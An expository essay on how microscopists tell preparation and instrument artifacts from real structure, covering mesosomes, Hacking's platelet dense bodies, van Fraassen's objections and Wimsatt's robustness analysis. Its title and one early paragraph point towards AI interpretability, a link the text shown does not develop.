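# Telling instrument artifacts from real structure: robustness reasoning in microscopy and its use in AI interpretability

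## How specimens are prepared for microscopes and where artifacts come from

An artifact in microscopy is a feature of an image that comes from specimen preparation, the instrument or later analysis rather than from the specimen itself. The mesosome is a standard example. In the 1950s and 1960s, electron microscopists kept finding a folded membrane body inside certain bacteria, and some thought it helped the cell distribute its DNA. Biologists now think that living bacteria have no such body. Nanne Nanninga, an Amsterdam microscopist, came to suspect this after starting to freeze cells of *Bacillus subtilis* and break them open around 1967. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* that the frozen cells had no visible mesosomes, but that mesosomes appeared in cells soaked in osmium tetroxide, a common preservative, before freezing.

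The question of whether a structure belongs to the thing being studied or to the method also comes up in AI research. Researchers use analysis tools to study what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, and some of the patterns they report may come from the tools. Microscopists have faced this problem for about two centuries and have documented many of their mistakes well.

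### What happens to a cell before anyone sees it

An electron microscope uses a beam of electrons, which can resolve much finer detail than light. No living cell meets the conditions this requires. Air would scatter the electrons, so the instrument works under high vacuum, where a wet specimen would dry out. Electrons also penetrate very little, so specimens must be thin. *Flash-and-Freeze*, a methods paper on imaging nerve endings, gives the necessary thickness as about 30 to 70 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Cells consist mostly of light atoms, which hardly deflect the beam, so an untreated slice would look almost blank.

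*Studying zebrafish nervous system structure and function in health and disease* describes the conventional routine, which starts with chemical fixation. The microscopist soaks the tissue in formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which link the cell's proteins together and hold its contents in place during the later baths. Older work on bacteria relied on osmium tetroxide. The microscopist then dehydrates the specimen in ethanol baths of rising concentration, because it has to be dry and the plastic resin used to support it does not mix with water. A solvent such as acetone replaces the ethanol, liquid resin gradually replaces the solvent, and the resin hardens into a block that allows the cell to be cut thinly enough. In *The Stack*, Delgado, Carrión and colleagues (2013) cut 60-nanometre sections of bacteria with a diamond knife. A bacterium one micrometre wide would yield about sixteen such sections,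 and a typical picture shows one of them.

Delgado and colleagues then stained the sections with uranium and lead salts. These metals stick to some parts of the cell more than to others, so the dark areas in the image show where metal collected in a dried, plastic-filled slice of a cell that had died some days earlier.

Each preparation step can damage the specimen. Fixatives take time to spread through tissue, so different parts of a cell are fixed at different times. *Inner ear tissue preservation by rapid freezing* lists the usual effects of fixation: tissue shrinks or swells, and lipids, proteins and DNA wash out or move. According to *Flash-and-Freeze*, aldehydes can also make synaptic vesicles, the tiny packets that hold a nerve cell's chemical signals, fuse with other membranes. Dehydration shrinks structures enclosed by membranes.

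### Freezing instead of fixing

Cryofixation, or rapid freezing, stops everything in the cell within milliseconds and leaves the water where it was. The water must freeze fast enough to set as a glass before its molecules can line up into ice crystals, which push dissolved material aside and pierce membranes as they grow. *Flash-and-Freeze* gives the required rate as at least 10,000 degrees per second, and *An introduction to sample preparation and imaging by cryo-electron microscopy* gives about a million. Pressure may explain part of the difference, since the lower figure comes from a discussion of high-pressure freezing.

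Water conducts heat badly, which limits how deep a sample vitrifies (turns glassy) when it is plunged into a very cold liquid. *Visualization and quantitative analysis of nanoparticles in the respiratory tract* reports that only the outer 10 to 20 micrometres vitrify. The damage further in is about 100 nanometres in scale, too small for a light microscope to show, so light microscopists could freeze tissue for decades without noticing a problem that ruins an electron micrograph. High-pressure freezing vitrifies thicker samples. Ice takes up more room than water, so a pressure of about 2,100 bar hinders crystals from forming. *Structural biology inside multicellular specimens using electron cryotomography* puts the workable thickness at up to some 200 micrometres.

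A microscopist can also add an antifreeze such as glycerol to suppress ice, but according to *Viral Infection at High Magnification*, these protective agents themselves alter the architecture of the cell. Adding them therefore brings back the risk of chemical change that freezing was supposed to avoid.

After freezing, many laboratories replace the ice with acetone at about −90 °C, a step called freeze substitution, and then embed, cut and stain the specimen much as in the chemical route. The acetone that Delgado and colleagues used for most of their samples contained osmium tetroxide. The frozen and chemical routes therefore share reagents, resin and metal stains, and differ mainly in that the frozen cell can no longer move when the chemicals reach it. Both routes might show a feature caused by the stain, so comparing them might not expose it as an artifact. A microscopist can avoid the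 shared steps by imaging the frozen specimen directly, provided it stays well below −137 °C, where glassy water starts to crystallise.

Freeze-fracture, which Hans Moor and coworkers in Zürich invented around 1960, avoids cutting sections. The microscopist freezes the specimen, breaks it in a vacuum at −100 °C or below, and deposits platinum and carbon on the fresh surface. The biological material is then dissolved, and the microscopist examines the metal replica. *Advantages and Limitations of Current Imaging Techniques for Characterizing Liposome Morphology* lists three remaining sources of artifacts: freezing too slowly, solvent molecules settling back on the broken surface, and distortion from the breaking itself. In routine work, microscopists often treat specimens with glutaraldehyde and glycerol before freezing, as *Topography of Lipid Droplet-Associated Proteins* notes. Nanninga's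 result on mesosomes depended on knowing exactly which cells had been exposed to a fixative.

Even a clean replica can be hard to interpret. Moor and Kurt Mühlethaler believed in 1963 that frozen specimens broke along one surface or the other of a membrane. Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that the break split the membrane through its fatty middle, so that a replica showed the inside of the membrane. Nanninga tested this by making replicas of both halves of a broken specimen, including the half normally thrown away, and searching about ten square metres of prints from each until the same bacterium turned up in both. Thin sections cut through fractured cells then supported Branton. *History of Gap Junction Architecture and Potential Role of Calmodulin* recounts that other workers coated red blood cells with marker proteins and found the markers only on unbroken surfaces. It adds that the early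 interpretations of freeze-fracture images of gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells, all proved wrong. The dispute was about what the particles in those images were, not whether they existed.

### Where artifacts come from

Microscopists worry most about artifacts from *preparation*. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared fresh, chemically fixed and rapidly frozen mouse brain. Chemical fixation reduced the thickness of the cortex by 16% and its length along one axis by 18%, and left the remaining axis unchanged, which implies a volume loss of about 31% (1 − 0.84 × 0.82). The space between cells made up 15.4% of the frozen tissue but only 2.5% of the fixed tissue. Electrical resistance and diffusion measurements in live rats give 18–22% for adult cortex, so the frozen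 tissue is much closer to living tissue, though its figure may still be a little low.

Korogod and colleagues also examined the shape of vesicles at synapses, the contacts between nerve cells. Anatomists had long used this shape to classify synapses. In fixed tissue, the vesicles at one type of synapse look flattened, about 41 by 28 nanometres, but in frozen tissue all the vesicles are round. To find the step responsible, the team fixed some tissue chemically, then froze it and embedded it at low temperature. The vesicles were still flattened, which points to the fixative rather than the drying. Although the flattening is an artifact, it still helps distinguish the two types of synapse, since the fixative flattens vesicles at only one of them, presumably because of some real difference.

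An artifact can also be a false detail in a real structure. Grados-Torrez, López-Iglesias and colleagues (2021), in *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, prepared the same plant samples by chemical fixation and by freezing, and found organised stacks of membrane with both methods. The stacks had a tight, convoluted, repeating pattern only after chemical fixation, and were looser and more irregular after freezing. In living cells under a light microscope, the stacks moved and changed shape, which fits the looser form better.

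The classic case of an artifact from *optics* dates from 1823, when the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards described all animal tissues as made of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, attributes these globules to the lenses. A simple lens focuses different colours at different distances, does the same with rays from its edge and its middle, and smears a point into something like a comet. Makers reduced the blur by placing a small opening behind the lens, but a small opening spreads light by diffraction, and Bracegirdle thinks the globules were diffraction effects. Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant, worked out how to combine lenses so that most of these faults cancelled, and in 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published descriptions of tissue without the globules. Bracegirdle later photographed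 striped muscle through Lister's 1826 microscope, and the fibres are clearly visible, although the modern sample was stained and so had more contrast than anything Hodgkin and Lister saw.

In hindsight, the globules' uniformity was a warning that the microscope might be producing them, since muscle, nerve and skin all showed the same small globules at the same size. According to *Microscopes* (Hacking, 1983), serious debates about whether the globules were real continued into the 1860s.

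Poor lenses may not explain every odd drawing, though. Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, looked at modern samples through eighteenth-century microscopes and found that the view often did not resemble the illustrations of the period. Foland concludes that preconceptions strongly influenced what people saw and drew, and that lens faults did not much limit the instruments' usefulness. The study concerns an earlier period than Milne-Edwards, so it does not rule out lens faults as a cause of errors in the 1820s.

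*Image processing* can add or remove structure after the image is recorded. Delgado and colleagues cleaned up their images of frozen sections with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a blurring filter. These filters suppress speckle but can also erase or merge real details a few pixels wide. More drastic processing is riskier. Software that averages thousands of noisy images can, under the wrong conditions, produce a convincing structure from noise alone.

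The observer can also introduce errors by choosing which pictures to keep. In *Microscopic Artifacts In The History Of Biology*, Davis collected stories about this from colleagues on a microscopy mailing list. Tina Carvalho, who had studied copepods (small crustaceans) for nearly ten years, said she had concentrated on the "pretty" species and set aside the "ugly" ones, whose tissue was full of whorls of membrane. Such whorls are a known artifact of fixation, and textbooks stated that invertebrates have no myelin, the membrane wrapping around nerve fibres. An undergraduate kept getting the whorls and pointed out that each had a nerve fibre in the middle. Ultrarapid freezing showed that they were real wrappings. Carvalho's selection had hidden a real structure, and an observer who keeps only the pictures that look right can also create a false one. Some selection is harmless. Delgado and colleagues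 decided which frozen sections to discard by using electron diffraction to test whether the ice was crystalline, a criterion that does not depend on what the cell in the section looks like.

### Checking an image without the original

In none of these cases could researchers settle the matter by comparing the image with the untouched cell. A light microscope can show a living cell, but it cannot resolve a mesosome's folds, and any method that can has its own preparation and its own faults. Researchers can only compare the image with known objects, with theory or with the results of other methods.

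Known objects are good for checking the instrument. Hacking describes metal grids that manufacturers make by drawing a large lettered grid in ink and shrinking it photographically, so anyone who looks at one through a microscope knows in advance what should be there. But a metal grid does not shrink in ethanol or leak lipids, so seeing it correctly is no evidence that a fixative left a bacterium unchanged. Theory has a similar limit, since it describes lenses very well but the behaviour of a particular membrane in osmium tetroxide much less well. Even in optics, Hacking doubts that theory accounts for much of our confidence in the images. He cites the field emission microscope, whose users kept trusting its pictures of molecules after physicists reversed the explanation of how it formed them.

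The most general way to check for an artifact is to compare different preparation methods, but the comparison is informative only if the methods differ at the suspect step. Delgado and colleagues found stacks of small discs in an Antarctic bacterium using five preparations, including freeze-fracture, direct imaging of frozen sections and a technique that begins with glutaraldehyde. The average thickness of the discs varied from 12.1 to 15.9 nanometres between preparations, but the stacks appeared in all five.

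A structure is robust if it appears under several methods that are at least partly independent, meaning that what would make one method err would not make the others err in the same way. In robustness reasoning, this agreement is evidence that the structure is real, because unrelated errors would seldom produce the same picture.

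## Dense bodies in blood platelets: the same structure in two unrelated microscopes

The philosopher Ian Hacking took his main example of robustness reasoning from his first experience of laboratory work. He published it in 1981 and again in 1983, in *Microscopes*. Under a low-power electron microscope, platelets, the small cell fragments that help blood to clot, show small dark dots even without a stain. Microscopists call these dots dense bodies, meaning only that they are dense to electrons. The dots moved and changed in density as cells developed and in disease, so researchers guessed that they might be important in the biology of blood. Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, expected to prove that they were artifacts.

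### Finding the same dots again

If the electron microscope was creating the dots, an instrument working on a different principle should not show them. A low-power electron microscope has about the same resolution as a very good light microscope, so Skaer could look for the same dots with light. A fluorescent stain reveals dense bodies, although some other techniques do not. A fluorescence microscope illuminates the stained specimen and records only the light that the specimen gives off at other wavelengths.

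The practical difficulty was finding the same speck in the same platelet after moving it from one microscope to the other. Skaer's slices sat on one of the metal grids described earlier, with a capital letter in each square. He photographed them in the electron microscope and picked out specimens in which the dense bodies formed a striking pattern. He then prepared those specimens for fluorescence microscopy, used the letter to find the same square, and photographed it again.

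The two sets of pictures showed the same grid, the same general cell structure and the same arrangement of dots. According to Hacking, Skaer knew within five minutes of examining them that he had been wrong. The result is more convincing because it contradicted his expectation, so he was not just seeing what he hoped to see. Biologists now know that dense bodies are calcium-rich storage compartments whose contents platelets release during clotting.

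### The argument from coincidence

In one microscope, electrons pass through the slice, and in the other, a dye absorbs light and re-emits it. Hacking argues that these processes have almost nothing in common, so if the dots were artifacts of the instruments, both processes would have had to repeatedly produce the same pattern in the same place. He calls that a "preposterous coincidence" and concludes that the dots are in the specimen. Allchin's *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* (1999) connects this reasoning to what the philosopher William Wimsatt calls robustness.

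Hacking's conclusion leaves open what dense bodies are, what they are made of and what they do. So he denies making the familiar argument that a scientific theory must be true because its success would otherwise be a miracle. No theory predicted the dots, and "dense body" is hardly a theoretical term. He also denies explaining anything, since saying that something unknown causes the dots adds nothing to the observation that they keep appearing in the same places.

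Hacking does not think the argument is conclusive either. He compares it to concluding that dark patches on a hot road are puddles and not a mirage because they appear in the same place from several angles. That conclusion may still be wrong. Knowing that something is there would not be enough either. Hacking repeats a story from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent about a 1947 cover of *Life* magazine, which presented an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. Stent complained that biologists then understood so little about genes that the caption made no sense.

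Not everyone accepts Hacking's description of his own argument. Saatsi (2005) cites an objection by Richard Reiner and Robert Pierson that Hacking is just inferring that the best explanation is true, a form of inference he criticises elsewhere. Saatsi agrees that it is hard to see how else the argument could work. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds a similar tension in Hacking's separate argument that electrons are real, which can be read as an inference to the best explanation although Hacking seems to deny it. This matters mainly to philosophers who distrust such inferences about things too small to see, because an argument that depends on one will not persuade them. A microscopist who only wants to know whether a feature is an instrument artifact can accept the inference and check which other explanations remain.

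### What the match leaves open

Preparation could still have created the dots before Skaer photographed the platelets. Both pictures show the same slice, so they share the effects of anything done to it beforehand. Suppose, using invented figures, that three explanations start out equally likely: living platelets contain the dots, preparation created them, or the electron microscope created them. If the dots are physically in the slice, whether from life or from preparation, a match is likely, say 90%. If the electron microscope created them, a match would be a rare coincidence, say one in a thousand. After a match, the probability that the electron microscope created the dots falls from a third to less than 0.1%. The other two explanations each rise to nearly 50%, and the match doesn't help choose between them because it is equally likely under both.

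The worry is smaller for dense bodies than for many structures because they appear in the electron microscope without staining. Skaer applied the fluorescent stain only afterwards, so it cannot have caused the dots in the electron images. But he still used slices, and Hacking does not describe how the platelets were preserved before slicing. A fold or a lump in a slice, for instance, would stop more electrons and could also hold more dye, so the two images could match where there was no dense body. Skaer also stained the slice after the electron beam had passed through it, so if the beam left marks that took up the dye, the fluorescence microscope would have shown them too.

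Hacking warns that most dyes used in light microscopy are strong poisons, so a stained cell is usually dead and quite likely damaged, with structures that the preparation produced. He also quotes a textbook by E. M. Slayter, who tells microscopists to establish that fine detail is not the result of damage during preparation. Comparing dense bodies in the two microscopes does not rule out such damage, but it was a good test of Skaer's suspicion that they might be an artifact of the electron microscope.

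Some of the other instruments in Hacking's chapter avoid this problem by not using stains. A polarizing microscope sends light vibrating in one direction through the specimen and then through a filter that blocks light vibrating in that direction. The field stays dark unless something in the specimen rotates the vibration. The fibres of striped muscle do this, so they show up without dye. A phase contrast microscope turns differences in how much parts of a transparent cell slow the light into differences in brightness. Finding the same structure in a stained slice and an unstained living cell would be evidence that damage during preparation did not create it, which two views of one slice cannot provide.

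Choosing specimens with striking patterns also made Skaer's comparison stricter. Suppose a slice has fifty places where a dot could appear, and each picture shows six dots. If the instruments scattered dots at random, the two patterns would match completely about once in 16 million pairs. With a single dot in each picture, they would match once in fifty. Real artifacts might instead gather along membranes or at the thickest part of a slice, which would make chance matches more common. Even so, an irregular pattern of several dots is much less likely to match by accident than a single dot.

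Skaer chose the specimens from the electron images alone, before anyone had seen them fluoresce, so he could not have been picking the cases that agreed. But he chose striking specimens, which may not have been typical, and Hacking does not say how many slices Skaer compared. The comparison shows that some dense bodies are part of the specimen, but it leaves open whether every dark dot in an ordinary platelet is one.

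### Intervention, optics and chemistry

Hacking puts the most weight on the coincidence, but he also trusts microscopes because experimenters can use them to intervene in what they see. He describes injecting a fluid into a chosen part of a cell. The experimenter makes a tiny glass needle under the microscope, watches it jerk through the cell wall, and squeezes a little lipid out of its tip by turning a screw on a plunger large enough to handle. If the experimenter is clumsy, the cell bursts and they have to start again with another. Someone who can do this has more reason to believe that the cell part is where the image shows it.

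Intervention gives the experimenter a known cause, which a second picture does not. Allchin compares it to calibration, in which someone feeds a known signal into an instrument and checks the output. Injection also takes place in an intact cell, so it avoids some of the preparation steps that could mislead someone looking at a dried slice. But Hacking does not report that anyone injected a dense body, so the injection example supports his general view of microscopes more than his view of platelets.

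Saatsi objects that the needle's tip is itself visible only through the microscope, so a sceptic could say that the experimenter is just watching one image push against another. The case for intervention would be stronger if anyone could see the result unaided. Larraín (2024), in *Should We Believe in Cells, or Just Remain Agnostic About Them?*, recounts such an example, which Charles and Carol Chihara published in 1993. A mite is barely visible to the naked eye, and its legs are visible only through a microscope. When an experimenter removes the legs under a microscope, anyone can see with the naked eye that the mite has stopped moving.

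Hacking also points to the errors that microscopists have learned to remove or ignore. He counts about eight main aberrations in a simple light microscope. In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, and Hacking thinks this was sensible, because most of what microscopes then showed came from their own faults. The modern interference contrast microscope still puts false fringes around objects, but its users learn from practice to disregard them, often without knowing the optics. This knowledge protects them only against errors that someone has already noticed, and Hacking says that microscopists are always on the lookout for others.

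Biochemistry provides a different kind of support by showing that a structure has its own chemical composition. By 1983, laboratories could combine an electron microscope with a device that identifies the elements in a single dense body. Larraín describes a more independent method, cell fractionation, in which researchers break cells open, spin the contents in a centrifuge, and test each layer for particular enzymes. His example is peroxisomes, small compartments that break down fats. Drugs that affect fat metabolism greatly increase the number of peroxisomes in electron micrographs, and they also increase the amount of catalase, an enzyme found in peroxisomes, in the layer that contains them. The two measurements change together even though the centrifuge and the enzyme test do not depend on how electrons form an image. Breaking cells open can create artifacts too, but they are unlikely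 to match those caused by slicing and staining.

### Van Fraassen and the shrunken grid

Hacking was also arguing against Bas van Fraassen, whose book *The Scientific Image* (1980) set out a view called constructive empiricism. On this view, science aims at theories that are right about everything people can observe, and someone can accept and use a theory without believing what it adds about things no one can observe. Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people could perceive it without instruments in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could go there and look. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, is not, because nobody can shrink to its size. Van Fraassen claims that a reasonable person may remain undecided about whether paramecia or dense bodies exist.

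Hacking replies with the argument of the grid. Nobody can shrink a person to inspect a microscopic object directly, but makers of lettered grids routinely shrink a drawing to produce a metal disc barely visible to the eye. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the original letters. Hacking says he knows the image is accurate because people made the grid to be that way. To doubt it, someone would have to suppose that the shrinking process failed and that a dozen unrelated microscopes all show the same false image.

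This argument relies on calibrating an instrument on a known object, whereas the argument from coincidence applies to an object of unknown form. The platelet experiment used both, because every picture of the dots included part of a lettered square. A microscope that badly distorted that area would have distorted the letters too.

Van Fraassen answered in *Images of Science* (1985), a volume of critical essays with his replies. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, summarises van Fraassen's answer as a charge of circularity. To know that the microscope's image of the grid is accurate, one must know that the photographic reduction preserved the pattern, and part of the evidence for that is the microscope's image. Hacking is open to the charge, since he says he knows the manufacturing process is reliable because the microscope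 confirms the results. In their review of the volume, Duncan and Lugg (1988) agree that Hacking assumes without argument that the reduction works. They also repeat van Fraassen's point that an electron is nothing like a small metal grid, so success with grids is little evidence about the more exotic objects of physics.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus has proposed a way out of the circle, which Saatsi sets out and defends. It starts with a series of grids that shrink in small steps, from one that anybody can read to one that nobody can. Where the eye can still check the microscope, the two agree. Nothing about the microscope changes at the size where human eyesight fails, so it is reasonable to trust it a little further. Saatsi adds that the reduction itself can be checked on large objects, which gives some reason to expect a grid before anyone looks at the disc through a lens. This removes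 the circularity, but it relies on the general assumption that nature does not behave differently at the limits of human sight.

Larraín offers a biological counterpart to the grid. Some frog eggs are more than a millimetre across, and anyone can watch one divide repeatedly until its cells are too small to see with the naked eye. Under the microscope, these smaller cells look like the visible ones. The reasoning works well for whole cells, but no one has watched a compartment inside a cell, such as a dense body, shrink from visible size. For compartments, Larraín relies instead on cell fractionation and Hacking's argument from coincidence.

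### Tuning instruments until they agree

Van Fraassen's reply to the argument from coincidence suggests that the instruments may agree because people have made them agree. In Kusch's summary, microscopists may have used one instrument as the standard for judging another, in which case the two are not independent. In Saatsi's broader version, learning to use a microscope largely consists of keeping the features that images share and discarding the ones that differ, which could create agreement whether or not the shared features are real.

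The claim about tuning is a weak explanation of the platelet experiment. A technician can adjust a fluorescence microscope until it shows a grid properly, and can correct its colours and focus, but none of these adjustments would determine where six dots appear in a platelet that nobody had looked at before. Tuning could have produced the match only if someone had adjusted the microscope against the electron image of the same slice, and Skaer expected the images to differ.

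The point about discarding differences is more serious. Suppose two instruments each produce 100 false spots, scattered over an area with 1,000 distinguishable positions. About ten spots will coincide by luck. A researcher who dismisses the rest as distortions will be left with two pictures that agree perfectly, though none of the ten spots is real. Counting how many spots agree before discarding any avoids this mistake. On Hacking's account, Skaer's whole arrangement matched, which is far more agreement than this kind of sifting would leave.

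Hacking is less careful about the techniques that do not show dense bodies, mentioning them only in passing. A microscopist can fairly set such a technique aside if they have a separate reason to expect it to miss the bodies, for example because the bodies are transparent to ordinary light without a dye. If the only reason for setting it aside is that it disagrees with the other techniques, van Fraassen's complaint applies.

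Van Fraassen has another explanation of the match, that the same object went into both instruments. As Kusch reports the argument, one object that interacts with similar mechanisms will give similar images, so nobody needs to add that the images resemble the object. Hacking would dispute the word "similar", since his case depends on the mechanisms being unrelated. Even so, van Fraassen grants most of what Skaer needed, because his explanation places the cause of the dots in the slice and not in the electron microscope. But he withholds belief that the slice contains small bodies arranged as the pictures show them. On Duncan and Lugg's similar reading, van Fraassen can let microscopists separate real structures from artifacts by their own standards and still ask whether anyone should believe in the structures that pass.

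Van Fraassen later changed his emphasis. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he proposes that people think of microscopes as engines that create new visible phenomena, not as windows onto a hidden world. He compares their images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations". Everyone can see and photograph a rainbow, but there is no coloured arch in the sky. Some public images do picture real things. For example, an observer can look at both a tree and its reflection in a pond and work out how they correspond. With a microscope image of a paramecium, he argues, the observer can only assume the correspondence.

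Critics answered that this gives the naked eye too much authority. Marc Alspector-Kelly, whose 2004 paper both Kusch and Larraín discuss, points out that the eye is a measuring device with faults of its own. The test for either an eye or an instrument should be whether the process connecting it to the object is reliable. *Experience Generalized* (2025) criticizes Hacking on similar grounds for asking whether people "see" with a microscope when human sight is prone to illusions. Its example is ptychography, in which a computer combines blurry, uninformative images into a clear picture. Nobody sees the specimen in the recorded images, but the picture can be informative if researchers understand the physical process well and can tell its artifacts from the properties of the specimen.

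Kusch thinks van Fraassen's 1985 replies succeed, but acknowledges that many if not most readers were unmoved. He also notes that van Fraassen did not answer the argument from intervention in them. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls the reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying". The reply may satisfy someone who only wants to show that remaining undecided is consistent, which Kusch says was van Fraassen's aim. It is less useful for deciding which dots to study, because its advice is the same for dense bodies as for the worst artifact.

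Van Fraassen has also said he would not much mind if others drew the line elsewhere. *How to Save van Fraassen's Own Antirealism* (Gava, 2018) quotes a 2008 remark that allows a reader to trust light microscopes and stay undecided only about electron microscopes. Such a reader would no longer doubt dense bodies, because a fluorescence microscope is a light microscope. The match then also tests the electron microscope against an instrument the reader already trusts. Magnus hopes to extend trust in this way from one instrument to the next wherever their ranges overlap, but Saatsi expects serious complications with the electron microscope, whose images need much more interpretation. Skaer's dots were within the range where the two microscopes overlap, unlike the folds of the mesosome.

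## Models of group selection: Wimsatt's robustness analysis and agreement that was not independent

The match between Skaer's two pictures was convincing because an electron beam and a fluorescent dye have so little in common. With most pairs of methods, it is harder to tell how much they share. The University of Chicago philosopher William Wimsatt set out the general form of this reasoning in "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination" (1981), which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprint with a later commentary by Wimsatt in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. The paper closes with a case from evolutionary biology in which the reasoning had gone wrong. A dozen mathematical models gave much the same answer, and Wimsatt argued that they did so because the modellers had made the same mistakes.

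### Levins, Campbell and the four procedures

Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the ecologist Richard Levins. In 1966 Levins pointed out that mathematical models of animal and plant populations have to leave out most of the biology, so a result may follow from the simplifications and be no evidence about real populations. A map reader knows that relative distances on the map match real ones and that the colours are arbitrary, but an ecologist often cannot say which parts of a model match reality and which are arbitrary.

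Levins proposed building several models of the same problem that share one biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models gave similar results, those results probably came from the shared biology. He called such a result a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* gives one of Levins's examples, that species in an uncertain environment will evolve broad niches, meaning that each can live in a wide range of conditions.

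The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by thinking about measurement. Psychologists have no perfect test of a personality trait, so they can only check imperfect tests against each other. Campbell advised scientists to measure each quantity in at least two ways that differ as much as possible in everything else. He rejected the view, held by some philosophers and scientists, that a quantity is whatever a particular procedure measures. On that view, two procedures measure two different quantities, so neither can correct the other, but Campbell thought that scientists clearly do correct and improve their instruments.

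Wimsatt combined these ideas into a method he called robustness analysis, which has four procedures. The researcher examines several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something, looks for whatever stays the same across them, works out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explains any disagreement. In the platelet case, Hacking dealt thoroughly with the agreement between the two microscopes but did not explain why other techniques disagreed.

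One of Wimsatt's examples, taken from Campbell, shows why disagreement needs explaining. Engineers sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many of them, which averaged out random noise and strengthened anything that stayed in place. The procedure also removed the moon Deimos, because it was in a different place in each picture. The scientists already knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to bring it back. Its absence from the combined picture did not show that it was an artifact.

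### Robustness as a criterion of reality

Wimsatt also proposed robustness as a criterion for what is real. People can find the edges of a table by looking, touching or knocking, and the edges are in roughly the same place each time. Few illusions could deceive all the senses so consistently. Dreams and hallucinations can involve several senses at once, but they do not stay consistent over time or between observers.

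Wimsatt thinks the same reasoning lies behind the seventeenth-century distinction between primary and secondary qualities. Galileo, Descartes and Locke held that primary qualities such as shape and size belong to objects, whereas secondary qualities such as colour, taste and sound depend on the perceiver. A person can detect shape by both sight and touch, but colour only by sight, which gave these philosophers some reason to suspect that colour was a product of sight.

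Campbell had suggested in 1958 that coinciding boundaries could show that a social group is real and more than a collection of individuals. Wimsatt illustrated this with Martha McClintock's 1971 study of menstrual cycles. As he describes it, 135 women in college dormitories began with cycles of different lengths and random timing, and after several months had fallen into 17 groups, each with a common rhythm. Each group consisted of the women who spent most time together. A researcher could therefore identify a woman's group either from her cycle or from a chart of her social contacts.

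H. Clyde Wilson argued in 1992 that errors of method had inflated the synchrony reported in McClintock's study and in later ones. Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank tracked 186 women in Chinese dormitories for over a year, and reported in 2006 that their cycles did not synchronise. They also reanalysed McClintock's study and found no more synchrony than chance would produce.

Cycles can appear to synchronize by chance. If one woman has a 30-day cycle and another has a 28-day cycle that starts ten days later, the gap shrinks by two days each time, so they coincide after five cycles and then drift apart again. A study that ended when they coincided would record the two women as having synchronized. The friendships in the dormitories were presumably real either way, but if Yang and Schank are right, Wimsatt's second way of detecting the groups detected nothing.

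Eronen defends robustness as a criterion for what is real, but revises it. Robustness comes in degrees, and many philosophers would deny that reality does. Scientists also have far more ways to measure electrons now than in J. J. Thomson's time, but electrons have not become more real. Eronen therefore treats robustness as a measure of how justified people are in believing that something is real, given the science of their time. On this version, Wimsatt was entitled to some confidence in the synchronised groups in 1981, though later readers are entitled to less.

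### The arithmetic of independence and shared faults

Wimsatt supported his case for multiple methods with some simple mathematics from the theory of reliability. Suppose that each step in an argument has a small probability p₀ of being wrong, and that errors at different steps are independent. The probability that a chain of m steps contains no error is then

(1 − p₀)ᵐ

which falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. With a 1% risk of error at each step, a hundred-step argument is sound only about 37% of the time. People often say that a chain is as strong as its weakest link, but Wimsatt points out that an argument of this kind is usually weaker than that, because any of its links might fail.

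Independent arguments for the same conclusion have the opposite effect. If there are m of them, each with probability p₀ of failing, the conclusion loses all its support only when every one of them fails, which has probability

p₀ᵐ

With p₀ = 0.1 and m = 3, the chance that all three arguments fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A conclusion supported by three such arguments is more secure than one supported by only the best of them. Wimsatt used this to criticise the ideal of deriving a whole science from a few axioms. Removing "redundant" assumptions lengthens the chains of argument and leaves fewer alternative routes to each result, so a single mistake does more damage.

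These formulas concern derivations, but the second also applies to methods of observation. Suppose a structure is absent from a cell, and each of m methods has a probability p₀ of showing it anyway. If the methods err independently, the probability that all of them show it is p₀ᵐ. If three such methods each show the false structure 10% of the time, all three will show it in one case in a thousand.

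Full agreement also becomes rarer when the structure is real. If each method detects a real structure 80% of the time, all three will detect it about 51% of the time (0.8³). Agreement is still good evidence, because it is about 500 times as likely when the structure is real as when it is not.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that affects all three methods at once, such as a chemical that every preparation uses and that creates the structure. The methods will then agree on a false structure either because the fault is present or, when it is absent, because all three happen to err separately:

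0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

This is about fifty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. Adding a hundred more methods with the same fault could not bring it below 0.05. Agreement is now only about ten times as likely when the structure is real as when it is not, compared with about five and a half times for one method alone, so the second and third methods add much less than they seem to. Wimsatt's paper has no term for a shared fault. This calculation extends his formula to include one, using invented figures.

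### Campbell and Fiske's test for a shared method

Nobody can work out from the methods alone how likely they are to share a fault, but data can sometimes reveal one. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed how to look for shared faults in psychological tests. They treated every test score as a mixture of the trait the test is meant to measure and the effects of the method, such as a habit of ticking "yes" on questionnaires.

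*Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Campbell and Fiske added *discriminant validity*, which means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of traits that are supposed to be different. To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation well above zero. This correlation should be higher than that between different traits measured by different methods, and preferably higher than that between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also relate to one another in a similar pattern whichever method is used.

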